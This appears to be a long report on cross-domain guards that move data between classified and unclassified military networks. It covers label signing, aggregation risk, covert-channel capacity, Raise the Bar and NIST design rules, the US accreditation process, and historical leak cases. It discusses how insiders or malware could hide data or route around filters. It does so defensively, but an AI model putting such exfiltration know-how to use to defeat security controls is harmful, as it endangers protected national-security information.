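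When the logistics officer labels the bridge report "Unclassified", software computes a short fingerprint of the report and label together and signs it with the officer's private key. The guard checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one character of the report or label has changed since the officer signed, the fingerprint no longer matches and the guard blocks the report. Otherwise, the guard checks that the officer has authority to apply that label and that policy allows the low side to receive reports with it. If both checks pass, the guard releases the report.

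This works equally well for a paragraph, a photograph or a spreadsheet, because the guard does not have to understand the content. Nordbotten, Mancini and colleagues (2015), in *Information sharing across security domains*, found label-based guards the most general solution for automatic transfer in both directions. The signature also protects the report in storage. Gjertsen (2013), in *Concept for trusted binding of metadata to data*, notes that a signed item can sit on an untrusted system-high network and go out through a guard later, as long as the signature stays intact.

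But the signature shows only who applied the label and that nothing has changed since. A wrong label can carry a perfectly valid signature.

The software on a system-high network makes this worse because it does not reliably separate material of different classifications. Gjertsen notes that an item marked at a low classification may unintentionally include more highly classified material. An officer who signs a Word file may be signing hidden text as well as the visible report.

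Gjertsen proposes taking labeling out of the ordinary network. When a Secret system-high network labels data automatically, it applies the label "Secret". To apply a lower label, a person must use a separate, trusted terminal that guarantees "what you see is what you mark". Systems that hold only one classification can label their output automatically, under the control of a small trusted module. Gjertsen acknowledges that manual labeling conflicts with the speed that military networks were supposed to provide, but expects it to remain necessary for a long time.

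The volume of data makes manual labeling even harder. Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015) say in *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange* that most data on a defense network has no label, that more unlabeled data arrives every day, and that people find labeling slow and laborious.

Nordbotten and colleagues consider two grounds for trusting a label, the item's origin and its content. Origin is enough for data from a weather station that has never been connected to anything secret, but not for the officer's report, because SIPRNet holds both secret and harmless information. A person or program then has to judge the report's content, which the guard was supposed to avoid by relying on the label.

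Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017) say in *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* that developers can build guards with high assurance but easily run into difficulty when they seek the same assurance for the labels that guards depend on. Guards therefore also search for dirty words to catch mislabeled items, and the team tried replacing the hand-written word list with a trained classifier. With a word list, at least, this is somewhat circular, because labels are used on the assumption that a machine cannot judge the content, yet the label is checked by a machine that judges the content by its words.

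Many of the guards were not especially trustworthy either. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. Nordbotten and colleagues found that most existing solutions ran on operating systems evaluated at EAL4, which they regarded as limited assurance. Some products did better. Norway's certification authority, SERTIT (2016), certified the Trusted Security Filter at EAL5 with an additional requirement. A higher rating gives more reason to trust the device, but it does not ensure that files are labelled correctly.

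### Items that are harmless one at a time

Even a guard that judged every item correctly could release a secret in pieces. Suppose the officer sends six records over two weeks, each listing a one-day closure of a different bridge to ordinary traffic. Each closure is unremarkable by itself, but the six bridges lie along a single road to the border, and the closures move steadily east. Together, the records show the brigade's route and speed.

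The American executive order on classification lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that meets the standard for classification. This is called "classification by compilation". Under this rule, the six records could be Secret as a set even if each is unclassified on its own.

Many guards cannot apply such a rule because they consider each item alone. Isode states this as a design principle for M-Guard, which keeps no record of earlier messages to use in later decisions. This makes the rules easier to write and lets a site run several guards side by side in case one fails. But if those guards share the traffic, none of them handles all six records.

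Reed and colleagues describe guards that track a whole exchange of messages, so that a reply can cross only if someone recently asked for it, and only to the person who asked. They expected such guards to be complex, because a guard must store earlier messages, track how far the exchange has progressed, and delete old messages before its storage fills up. They advised developers to avoid needing such guards where possible by combining many small messages into one larger document, which would also let the filter check related facts together.

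Tracking the order of messages is still much easier than detecting when a combination of items is secret. A guard would need a list of the combinations that matter, which officials may not have written in advance. It would also need a record of what the recipient has already learned through other guards, phone calls or the newspaper. It might have to store the six bridge records for weeks, and that store would itself be a classified compilation. A human reviewer who approves items one by one has the same difficulty, though someone who handled all six records might notice the pattern.

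### When the high side is compromised

The clerk and the logistics officer made honest mistakes, which content checks are better at stopping than deliberate leaks. An insider or a hostile program on the high side can tailor the text, the file and the declared label to pass the filters.

Nordbotten and colleagues judge that a guard relying on correct labels protects significantly better than a simpler filter against both insiders and malicious software on the high side. A program that has taken over an office computer cannot produce a valid signature if the only key for signing lower labels is on a separate terminal. It might still hide something in a document that a person then labels in good faith, so the terminal has to show the person everything in the item. Signatures also cannot stop an authorized person from leaking a secret by signing it.

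Strict formats help in another way, by limiting how much any one item can carry. The four fields of the bridge record that cross the guard show roughly how much. If there are 200 bridges, 30 possible start dates, 10 possible lengths of closure and 8 weight limits, the number of different valid records is

200 × 30 × 10 × 8 = 480,000.

Choosing one of 480,000 possibilities conveys log₂(480,000), or about 19, bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 200-character remarks field, using only 26 letters and the space, could convey up to 200 × log₂(27), or about 950, bits. A hostile program could therefore send roughly fifty times as much information through the remarks field as through the other fields combined. It could send far more in an Office document or a photograph.

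These are upper limits on how much information the contents of the fields could convey. A program that sent false closures would also soon draw complaints from truckers who found the bridges open. But no schema can reduce the limit to zero while keeping the records useful, because a record with only one possible value would give the contractor no information.

A site can also limit how often items cross. If the guard accepted one bridge record an hour, the fields could carry at most about 450 bits a day, or fewer than a hundred letters. That is still enough for a date and a place, so rate limits are more useful for protecting a large database than one short secret. Isode offers a rate limit as an option but warns that it creates a new weakness, because a system that floods the guard with messages can keep legitimate ones from getting through.

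The Norwegian team of Nordbotten and colleagues generally advises keeping domains isolated by default and connecting them only when there is a real need to exchange information. Where information only has to move up to a more highly classified network, they prefer a diode, which lets data flow in only one direction and so removes the release path.

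## Raise the Bar: how a guard must be designed since the late 2010s

Raise the Bar is the NSA's strategy for improving American cross-domain solutions, together with the requirements for designing, testing and using them. The NSA intends it to cover every solution that protects US classified information or is for sale abroad. The publicly known parts deal mostly with how designers arrange and protect a guard's filters, and much less with what the filters look for.

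### The office behind the requirements

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO), part of the NSA, writes the requirements. It replaced the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office. According to Adam, the new office has operated since 2017, but the chief information officers of the Defense Department and the intelligence community formally established it on February 15, 2019.

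Some accounts date the start of Raise the Bar to 2016 and others to 2018. The earlier date would place its start under the old office. It was under way by August 2019, when BAE Systems offered customers an upgrade to a guard built to the new design patterns in a press release, *BAE raises the bar for multi-domain cybersecurity* (2019).

The latest version of the requirements that officials have named in public is 4.1, dated July 11, 2022. Adam says that the office updates the requirements every year, yet both he and De Silva were still listing version 4.1 in 2024. A newer version may well exist on Intelink, the restricted government network where the office publishes its documents. The requirements were still in use in 2026, when ExecutiveBiz reported that an updated guard from the manufacturer Everfox had completed the office's latest test cycle and that agencies could deploy it under Raise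 the Bar.

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (January 2022) made the NSA's director, acting through the NCDSMO, the focal point for cross-domain work on national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. The office was to advise the owners of these systems, develop standards and filtering requirements, and run the testing program.

The memorandum also gave the NSA 60 days to order every agency with a cross-domain solution on such a system to confirm that the solution kept usable logs and had the latest patches. Agencies had to report their progress in upgrading to a version that complied with Raise the Bar, and their plans had to mention any lack of funding that might prevent the upgrade. They also had 90 days to set up an inventory of their cross-domain solutions. These orders suggest that the NSA did not yet fully know which guards were in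 use or how many were out of date. Agency heads could exempt some systems, for example where compliance was impracticable for a military or intelligence activity.

That arrangement lasted until June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded NSM-8 and the 1990 directive behind the NSA's older authority. The NSA still tests products and sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions, but it now sets them through the Committee on National Security Systems, where the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office also have seats. The new memorandum does not name the NCDSMO or Raise the Bar, and it gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA's directives under NSM-8 to keep.

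### Redundant, always invoked, independent, non-bypassable

The full requirements are restricted, so the public knows the main design principles from companies that sell guards. *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, a web page from the American manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, lists four: redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable, or "RAIN". An official source, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers much of the same material in more detail, but it is a general catalog from which agencies choose controls, not the text of Raise the Bar.

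Suppose the logistics officer on SIPRNet attaches a JPEG map to the report about the bridge, and the guard has to make sure the image contains no hidden data.

Redundancy means that one failure does not leave the guard open. A guard with two image filters in sequence meets this principle because the second can catch hidden data that the first misses, whereas one flaw in a single filter is enough to let the data out.

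The second filter is of little use if it has the same flaw as the first, so the filters must also be independent. NIST defines this as using different code and supporting libraries, and running as separate processes. Its example is a pair of JPEG filters built on libraries from different vendors. A site could easily fail this test without realizing it by buying filters from two companies that both use the same open-source library to read images. A single malformed image might then crash both filters or let an attacker take control of them.

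Adding an independent set of filters reduces misses but increases false blocks. The guard in the earlier example receives ten secret items among 10,000 a day and misses one of them. If the site adds a second set of filters that is just as accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, misses fall to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. False blocks roughly double, from about 100 a day to about 199, because either set can stop an item. If both sets make exactly the same errors, the second changes neither number.

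Separately written code can still produce the same errors. Two word filters from rival companies that search for the same list of terms would both release the officer's sentence about the armored brigade. NIST's definition protects against software faults but does not require the two filters to look for different things.

"Always invoked" means that every filter the ruleset requires for an item runs each time. The guard must inspect the officer's map even if the last thousand maps from the same office were clean. It also must not choose filters by file name, because an insider could rename the map "report.txt" to avoid the image filters. NIST therefore wants guards to check a file's contents against the specification for its type instead of relying on its name.

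A guard is non-bypassable if every route from the high side to the low side passes through the filters. One way to ensure this is to let the program that sends items to the low side read only the output of the last filter. A guard with excellent filters would still fail if technicians connected a backup server to both networks, since files could travel through the server without reaching the guard. Owl applies the principle to hardware and the physical surroundings as well as to software. Administration is an obvious weak point, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires staff to manage such devices over a secure path isolated from all the connected networks.

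The assured pipeline of the 1990s Mail Guard already aimed to make its filters always invoked and non-bypassable. Redundancy and independence deal with filters that run every time but may still be faulty, a problem the pipeline's proof deliberately left aside.

### One-way hardware and the protocol break

Software mistakes can open a route around the filters, so Raise the Bar also relies on hardware diodes. A diode typically has a light source at one end of a fiber and a sensor at the other, with nothing that could send light back. An attacker who takes over the computers at both ends still cannot reverse the flow of data.

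According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, one of the most significant Raise the Bar requirements is that all data sent to or from a high-threat network must cross a hardware-enforced one-way link, or data diode. Owl counts both the internet and unclassified government networks as high-threat, so by its description every connection between SIPRNet and NIPRNet needs a diode. Owl sells diodes and has an interest in the rule. BAE Systems, which also sells them, likewise called them a requirement in 2019.

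Ordinary network connections cannot work across a diode because they need traffic in both directions. With TCP, the protocol behind most e-mail and web traffic, the receiver acknowledges each batch of data and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A guard solves this with a protocol break. A program on the high side completes the connection with the officer's mail server, sends the acknowledgments itself, and extracts the report. It passes the report through the diode in a simple one-way format, often with extra data for correcting errors, because the far end cannot request a resend. A second program receives the report and opens a new connection to the contractor's server.

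The break also improves security because none of the original packets crosses, so a hostile program on the high side cannot hide secrets in their headers. However, the sending program gets no confirmation over the diode that the report arrived.

On a release path, the diode allows data to flow only toward the low side. It does not check the content, so it will carry a Secret war plan as readily as a bridge report. It is there to prevent someone on NIPRNet from sending commands back up the path to attack the filters or the network behind them.

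Data going up to the high side needs a separate path, with its own diode pointing the other way. The Australian Signals Directorate says that diodes make it harder for an attacker to break in and carry data out by the same route. If a site has a path in each direction, hostile software can still enter through the upward path and send secrets out through the downward one.

Some designs place an isolated zone between two diodes, an arrangement the Australian Signals Directorate calls a "diode sandwich". Filters can work inside the zone without a direct two-way connection to either network.

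### A Word file and the NIST controls

NIST's control AC-4, on information flow, has a long series of numbered enhancements, most of them written for cross-domain solutions. Each is a general requirement with blanks for an agency to fill in. They are easiest to follow with a complicated file. Suppose the officer sends the bridge report as a Word document that contains the map and a small spreadsheet of detour times. A guard that applied the main controls could handle it in this order:

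1. **Identification.** The guard confirms from the contents that the file really is a Word document and that the ruleset allows that type.
2. **Decomposition.** It separates the text, the map, the spreadsheet and the document's properties, so that each goes to suitable filters. If the spreadsheet contains another file, the guard opens that too. Owl calls this recursive decomposition. NIST advises agencies to prohibit files nested more deeply than their tools can inspect.
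3. **Normalization.** The guard reads each part into a standard internal format and builds a fresh copy from it, as guards for XML records do. NIST considers this one of the most effective defenses against attacks and large classes of data theft.
4. **Sanitization.** The guard removes or alters anything that the low side should not receive. It might delete the name of the officer's unit and slightly change the map's pixels to disrupt a hidden message.
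5. **Policy filters.** Filters check the size, structure, permitted values and forbidden words. The agency decides in advance whether a failure means that the guard blocks the item, strips out the offending part, modifies it or puts it in quarantine.
6. **Human review.** A person examines the item if the agency has required it for this kind of transfer.
7. **Completion check.** A coordinating program confirms that each filter ran in the right order and finished without an error. It distinguishes a filter that crashed from one that worked properly and rejected the file.
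8. **Transfer.** A small program confirms that the content has completed filtering and passes it on. This program does no filtering itself, since NIST wants it to be simple enough for people to be confident that it works.

Content that fails the guard's checks must not reach the receiving system. NIST says it could corrupt that system, a reason that makes most sense for incoming files. For the officer's report, the more serious danger is that it reveals a secret.

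NIST's sanitization control concerns malicious content, hidden data and accidental spillage in a transfer, but the accompanying discussion describes wiping hard drives and DVDs. That discussion seems to belong to the separate control on disposing of storage media. It does not explain how thoroughly a guard should clean a Word file.

The control on human review matters most for ordinary prose. NIST expects agencies to write filters wherever a machine can make the decision. Where full automation is impossible, a person may replace the filters or work alongside them. NIST's category of "unstructured data" includes written text whose form does not help in writing rules about its classification, such as a sentence explaining why a bridge is closed. Under the modern controls, free text therefore still needs a human reader, much as it did for Sudduth in 1995.

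The word "may" also means that the general control does not require agencies to have a person review every paragraph, so an agency could decide to rely on word lists and accept the risk.

### Why the filters run one after another

NIST asks for a linear pipeline, in which each filter receives its input from the one before. It warns that running filters for the same type of data in parallel generally creates a risk that data will bypass a filter or that a filter will not run at all.

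A parallel design would be faster. The guard could send copies of the officer's map to five filters at once and release the map when all five approve. If each filter takes two seconds, the guard can decide in two seconds instead of ten.

But the original map has to be stored somewhere in the meantime, and the release program needs access to it. That program can therefore read unfiltered data from the high side. A bug or a successful attack could make it release the map before the verdicts arrive, or release a different file from the one the filters examined.

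The release program also has to handle a filter that doesn't respond. If four filters approve the map and the fifth has crashed, a badly written program might count four approvals and no objections as a pass. In a linear pipeline, each filter works on the output of the one before it, so a crash at any stage stops the release without a program having to count approvals correctly.

Running filters in parallel is also harder when they change the map. If one removes the location data and another rewrites the pixels, each produces a different version, and the guard has to combine them into a new file that none of the filters has examined. When the filters run in sequence, the second works on the first one's output.

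A linear pipeline also limits what an attacker can do after taking over a filter near the end. That filter has no access to the rest of the high network, so it can misuse only the data that earlier filters have passed to it. The attacker could still steal a secret if a hostile program had disguised it as harmless content and the compromised filter decoded it.

NIST's warning applies to parallel filtering of a single type of data. A guard can have one pipeline for images and another for text, and a busy site can run several complete copies of the same pipeline, as long as every item goes through all the filters in one of them.

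### Where Britain, Australia and New Zealand differ

The allied agencies agree with most of this, but some of their rules differ. New Zealand is the strictest about which networks may connect. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) forbids any gateway that lets data flow directly from a Secret network to an unclassified one, or from a Top Secret network to anything below Secret. In New Zealand, the officer's report could not go straight from a Secret network to the contractor, but would have to pass through a network at a level in between.

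The GCSB requires any connection it allows between classified networks and lower ones to use a diode and physically separate equipment in each direction. It notes that such gateways generally handle only highly structured formal messages. Its rule that a trusted person must authorize all exports is also stricter than NIST's controls, which let an agency automate a release when a machine can make the decision.

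Australia requires isolated upward and downward paths and protocol breaks at each network layer. The two paths must have independent security functions, so that a fault in one direction does not weaken the other. NIST uses "independent" differently, for two filters that check the same type of data on the same path, so a guard could satisfy either rule while breaking the other. Australian agencies must also consult the Australian Signals Directorate when they plan a cross-domain solution or add a connection to one, and must follow its directions.

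Britain has moved furthest from relying on an approved device. The NCSC tells organizations to start with the data flows they need and the attackers they expect, and then choose controls for the whole route. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the 2026 guidance largely replaces the agency's older security principles for new designs, and the agency is phasing out its previous patterns for importing and exporting data. The NCSC's reasons for the revision include the use of AI to find unknown weaknesses. This approach suits modern systems with many connections, but organizations have more work to do because they must judge for themselves whether their combination of controls is good enough.

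### Complexity, price and departing vendors

Each added protection has to be built, tested and patched. Using two independent image filters means keeping two libraries up to date, and both have to process files that an attacker may have designed to break them. An extra filter can catch errors that another makes, but its code could also contain bugs.

Soon after the requirements came out, Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* warned customers to expect effects on cost, performance and operating procedures, and said some vendors would leave the market. The company gives no figures and names no vendors. It presents the overall change as positive, as expected from a business that sells the required hardware, but it was still bringing its own guards into compliance. The White House's 2022 demand that agencies report funding barriers is better evidence that cost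 was an obstacle.

Adam estimates that a new guard takes at least two to five years to develop and costs millions of dollars. He recommends buying an existing one if possible, or paying to modify it. American officials are pushing sites to replace their local guards with centrally run services, which should reduce the long-term cost of security and maintenance. But a fault in a shared service could affect many more users than a fault in one site's guard.

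The Australian Signals Directorate warns that running a cross-domain solution securely is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar size. Organizations often overlook the need for a secure supply chain, safe transport and disposal, and specialists with security clearances.

Adam notes that all of a guard's software updates and patches come from its vendor, and that sites must keep installing them for as long as the guard is in use. If the vendor leaves the market and nobody takes over its product, the site must eventually either replace a guard that still works or run one that no longer gets security fixes.

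## How a guard is tested and approved for use

Before a guard goes into use, the US Defense Department decides whether the product is sound enough for its organizations, based mainly on laboratory tests. It also decides whether a particular site may use the guard to move specific data between two specific networks. Because that decision also depends on the data, the networks and who is at the other end, a site needs its own approval even for a guard that has passed testing.

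The main public rules are in the US Department of Defense's cross-domain policy of 2015 and the *Defense Information System Network Connection Process Guide* (2023) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks. Both documents predate the White House's changes of June 2026, so some titles and forms may be different now. The intelligence agencies have their own procedures for JWICS.

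Adam divides the process into four phases: definition, verification, validation and post-accreditation. For example, an Army logistics command might want a guard to send its XML bridge records from SIPRNet to NIPRNet, where a trucking contractor can receive them.

### Definition: whether the site needs its own guard

Each military service and defense agency has a cross-domain support office, and a command must contact its office before committing money to a guard. The Army's office is the Army Cross Domain Management Office, according to the US Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution and Data Transfer Management* (2019). The command describes the data, its structure and the filtering it needs. A colonel or civilian equivalent with authority over the money signs a memorandum confirming the need. The support office may still conclude that the command can do its job without a guard.

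If the need is real, the next step is to see whether a centrally run service can meet it. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes one such service, which uses an Amazon product to replace manual chores such as burning CDs.

In October 2018 the department suspended purchases of new guards for single sites, subject to exemptions. Guards for vehicles, ships and aircraft can follow an easier route. For most other guards, the service providers state whether they can carry the data. If a provider can but the command still wants its own guard, the command may need an exemption memorandum signed by a general or an official of similar rank.

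The request then goes above the command. The Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board reviews it and recommends a guard. An authorization working group makes most decisions, and the department's Information Security Risk Management Committee takes the riskier cases and most exemptions. Suppose no provider can carry the bridge records and the working group approves a local guard.

### Verification: the baseline list and the laboratory

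The command must normally choose a guard from the NCDSMO's baseline list. To get a guard onto the list, its sponsor needs a certified laboratory to state that the guard correctly implements its functional and security requirements. The sponsor must also show that there is money to support and maintain the guard.

The office also keeps a "sunset list" of guards that sites must replace. A guard can end up there because its parts are no longer supported, a newer version has replaced it, nobody needs what it does any more, or it has serious security problems. To run a guard that is on the sunset list or never reached the baseline list, a site needs a letter of exception and a plan to move to one on the baseline list.

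If no listed guard fits, someone has to modify one or build a new one, and a laboratory has to test the result. *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, by the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, is the fullest public description of this lab-based security assessment. It gives the main steps as follows.

1. The vendor submits detailed design documents, and the NCDSMO reviews them.
2. A certified laboratory with relevant experience takes on the guard.
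3. The laboratory confirms that the paperwork is in order and the device works. It then settles the scope of the tests.
4. Testers spend six to nine months checking the guard against security and functional criteria, including Raise the Bar.
5. The laboratory's findings produce a technical risk rating.

Penetration testers also read the guard's source code, search for unknown weaknesses and try to subvert its protections. Under the department's policy, the NSA either does this work or oversees it. The NSA also evaluates the laboratories before they receive certification.

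A guard can complete the process with known weaknesses. Its owner must deal with all high-risk findings before the guard goes to a site for testing, but can defer lesser ones under an agreed plan. Owl calls the assessment unusually opaque, and outsiders generally cannot learn which weaknesses remain in a listed guard.

Adam estimates that building a new guard takes two to five years or more. If Owl's figure for laboratory testing is typical, most of that time goes on other work. Owl says the phase before development is usually the longest, because the parties must write and revise the design documents and find someone to pay the laboratory's fees.

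The bridge command has found a suitable guard on the list, so it can skip laboratory testing, but it still needs a risk rating for its own plan. The support office rates the risk from the data and most of the risk of attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency rates the type of partner at the other end, and DISA rates the threat from the network connection. The advisory board then votes on whether the overall rating is right.

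### Validation: testing the guard at the site

Assessors test the guard again on site because laboratory tests cannot show whether the command has connected and configured it correctly. The guard must be connected to the real networks for this test before it is approved for regular use, so the working group gives temporary permission, normally for two weeks within a 90-day window. The assessors check the guard's configuration and the protections around it, and a red team may also play the part of an attacker.

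The support office compares the test results with the assumptions behind the risk rating. If they match, and the department has used this kind of guard before, the command can usually start sending records without going back to the boards. If they differ, the office revises the rating and the boards consider the case again.

A guard needs two approvals. The command's authorizing official, a senior person responsible for the security of its systems, accepts the risk to the command. The working group or the risk committee accepts the risk to the rest of the department, because an attacker who gets through one guard may reach many other users of SIPRNet. DISA then issues an authorization letter, which the guard must have before it may carry operational data.

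If an urgent mission cannot wait for the full review, the chair of the working group can approve interim use within 24 to 48 hours. The full review follows, so a guard may be in use before the normal evidence exists.

### Post-accreditation: patches and yearly reviews

The boards can approve a guard for up to three years, but DISA generally issues the letter for no more than one year at a time. To renew it, the authorizing official states that the command still needs the guard, that the guard's configuration has not changed, and that it has been tested. The command also assesses its own protections. Inspectors visit at least once every three years to check these self-assessments, so in most years the review depends heavily on the command's own reports.

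Adam warns that agencies cannot install a guard "and forget about it". They must install the vendor's patches, replace components that lose support, and have staff watch for attacks. For weapon systems, he says, building the guard into specialized hardware can greatly reduce the long-term cost.

A guard's approval covers one exact configuration, which frequent patching changes, so DISA requires sites to submit patches and upgrades for approval unless the advisory board agrees that a patch is minor. To avoid interrupting a service, the working group sometimes lets an upgraded guard run for 30 days after its site test, before the support office has reviewed the results.

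Anyone who finds a guard running without approval, or outside its approved configuration, must report it up the chain of command immediately. Commanders then decide whether to disconnect the guard.

### The kinds of test

Adam's briefing defines some of the tests and only names others, because the full definitions are in a restricted NCDSMO document. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from a test's name.

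| Test | What it covers | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory assessment | Every feature, including those the customer will not use, with a focus on new or changed ones | A newly developed guard |
| Delta laboratory assessment | Everything that has changed since the last test | A change to a guard that a laboratory has already tested |
| Regression laboratory assessment | Fixes for problems found in a full or delta assessment | The vendor's repairs |
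| Modular pipeline component test | Probably a single filter or other module | Probably a new or replaced module |
| Ruleset test | Probably whether the guard applies a site's rules correctly | Probably a new or edited ruleset |
| Site-based assessment | The configured guard at its site, or at a depot where staff prepare it | A planned installation, and probably many later changes |

Owl uses "regression testing" differently, to mean a check that the assessment itself has not damaged the guard. Adam also lists an extended site-based assessment and tests by the developer. A guard for a weapon system may need further tests to check that it works with the other equipment, and one for an aircraft or vehicle may need a safety test.

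### A new field, then a new filter

Suppose the command's guard has been running for six months when the contractor asks what time each bridge will reopen. The command wants to add a four-digit field to the permitted record, with values from 0000 to 2359. The command would edit the schemas and add a rule that checks the range, but would not change the guard's software.

The command must go through its support office even for this edit. The advisory board or the working group must approve a change to a working guard in advance.

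The public rules do not specify which test the change would trigger, but by inference it would be a ruleset test and perhaps a short site-based assessment, not a laboratory assessment. Adam counts using a listed guard with new rulesets or schemas as buying it, and says that a laboratory must test a modified guard. However, the department's policy also requires laboratory work after a significant change to security-relevant configuration. A four-digit time is unlikely to count as significant, but a 200-character remarks field might.

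The vendor then replaces the filter that checks records against the schemas. The policy explicitly requires a laboratory assessment for a new filter, and its wording seems to cover a language model used as a filter. If a laboratory has already assessed the guard, only the affected security controls need testing.

That suggests a delta assessment, although this is again an inference. If the guard is modular, a component test might be enough. Heckman and colleagues proposed something similar in 2012 to reduce recertification. If the testers found that the new filter accepted February 30 as a date, the vendor would fix the filter and the laboratory would run a regression assessment. The command would still need approval to install the new version, and probably another site-based assessment.

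A similar rule applies to shared services. A provider can add customers through a shortened procedure only if the new customers use the same filter version, data type and pair of networks as the case the boards approved. Any change to the filter requires a new risk rating and a new approval.

### The ruleset as the standard

Testers can use the ruleset to determine whether a guard should release or block an individual record. For example, if they submit a reopening time, the guard should release 0430 but block 2575 or a sentence. They can also crash a filter on purpose or look for a way to bypass it. Good results from these tests are strong evidence that the guard enforces its ruleset and that records cannot skip the filters.

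But suppose the bridge reopens at 0430 because the armored brigade will have finished crossing by then. The guard releases the time, as the ruleset requires, and passes the test. Several such times could reveal the brigade's speed, as the closure dates did in the earlier example. The testers have no list of everything that is secret to check the ruleset against.

People examine the ruleset before the guard goes live. The owner of the information specifies what may cross, and the support office and the boards consider how sensitive it is. An experienced reviewer might well ask why the contractor needs the exact time. But reviewers are judging a type of record in advance, perhaps before anyone has planned the brigade's move. Because filters have limits, the policy requires human review of items that a particular guard cannot handle adequately alone.

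The public rules do not set a maximum rate of misses in real traffic. A laboratory could measure how often a filter fails to find the words on its list, but measuring how many secrets it lets through would require someone to identify the secrets in a large sample of real messages.

### Six message filters under the Common Criteria

Under the Common Criteria, the developer has more say in what the evaluators test. The developer writes a "security target" that describes what the product does, which threats it counters and which assumptions it relies on. The evaluators then check the product against that document.

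BAE Systems' *Military Message Handling System (MMHS) Filters v1.1.1 Common Criteria Security Target* (2006) covers six filters in a guard for the Canadian military. The company submitted the first version in July 2003 and the final one in April 2006. It chose its own requirements from the Common Criteria catalog and did not claim to meet any standard profile for products of this type.

Three of the filters together let through only correctly formatted messages with routine or lower priority and no request for a signed receipt. A fourth blocked attachments. A fifth required a valid security label no higher than "Protected B", a Canadian marking for sensitive information outside the main classification levels. The sixth checked the label and the recipient's clearance against set limits.

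The logistics officer's sentence about the armored brigade would pass all six if it arrived as a routine message marked "Unclassified", because the security target did not require the filters to check the label against the text.

The target also rested on three assumptions:

- Administrators would configure and maintain the filters as the manual instructed.
- A trusted operating system, evaluated at EAL5 or higher, would protect the filters' files.
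- Information could not pass between the networks without going through the filters.

The third assumption covers the property that the developers of the 1990s Mail Guard worked hardest to prove. Leaving it out of an evaluation of six filters was reasonable, because the filters cannot control how the rest of the guard uses them. The evaluation also excluded the software that took messages apart for the filters and the software that then delivered or rejected them. Its findings about the filters would still hold even if the guard delivered a message that a filter had rejected.

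The company aimed for EAL4, a level that requires evaluators to examine part of the code, run a sample of tests and search for vulnerabilities. The security target assumed that attackers would have average expertise, few resources and moderate motivation. Such attackers are much weaker than the foreign intelligence services that a guard on a military network is likely to face.

The American process tests much of what BAE Systems assumed. The laboratory examines the whole guard, including possible ways around its filters, and the site assessors check the configuration. An EAL4 certificate for the filters alone is therefore much weaker evidence about a guard in operation than a place on the baseline list followed by a successful site assessment.

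## Publicly known failures, 2008 to 2026

Governments usually classify the failures of their guards. Publicly disclosing that one model of guard lets a certain file through would show an adversary where to attack, so people who find such a fault report it to their commanders and the vendor. Even the classified records don't include failures that nobody noticed.

A thin public record is weak evidence that guards are reliable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American guards had twenty serious failures in these years, and each independently had a 2 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, compared with 100 percent if there had been no failures. An empty public record would therefore be only about 1.5 times as likely with no failures as with twenty.

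Officials have given a few indirect hints of failures. Serious security problems can put a guard on the NCDSMO's sunset list, though outsiders cannot see which guards, if any, were listed for that reason. The White House's 2022 order on usable logs suggests that some sites may have been unable to count their own misses, even in secret.

The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. Most came to light because a prosecutor charged someone, a journalist obtained the data or a regulator investigated, which favors large leaks by people over small ones by machines. These cases help analysts work out how secrets escape, but not how often they escape by each route. The official accounts of the best-known cases do not identify a guard as the cause, and in most of them the data did not pass through one.

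### Leaks that went round the guard

In 2008 somebody put an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, described the incident in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive, and the code spread through US Central Command's network to classified and unclassified computers. Lynn called the result a "digital beachhead" from which data could go to servers under foreign control. He did not say how much data, if any, the attackers obtained. The *Washington Post* reported in 2011 that NSA analysts found the code when it tried to contact its controllers from inside a classified network.

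The relevant filters here were those for incoming files. A guard that took each file apart and rebuilt it would have had a good chance of removing the hostile code, but only if staff had sent files through it. The military banned memory sticks that November and relaxed the ban in early 2010. Turning off the ports was a more direct remedy than any filter, although people then needed another way to move files.

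In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of files from classified networks onto rewritable CDs and sent the files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She told her court-martial in 2013 that she had first saved some of the military reports partly as a backup for work, because the network was unreliable. An analyst carrying a disc would not have looked odd.

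The Pentagon acknowledged in November 2010 that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media, and that it could do little to detect unusual behavior on its classified networks. It introduced a two-person rule for moving data from classified to unclassified systems. In March 2011 officials told the Senate that they had disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers, but had left it enabled on about 12 percent because of operational needs.

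A guard would have stopped some of this material if every file had had to pass through it. Manning's files included 251,287 State Department cables. By WikiLeaks' count, 15,652 were Secret, 101,748 were Confidential and 133,887 were unclassified. Each cable was marked with its classification, so a simple search for markings would have stopped the Secret and Confidential cables unless she had altered the text. Most of the unclassified cables, which made up 53 percent of the total, would have passed. A rate limit would have been more useful against these. At 100 cables a day, sending all the unclassified ones would have taken more than three and a half years.

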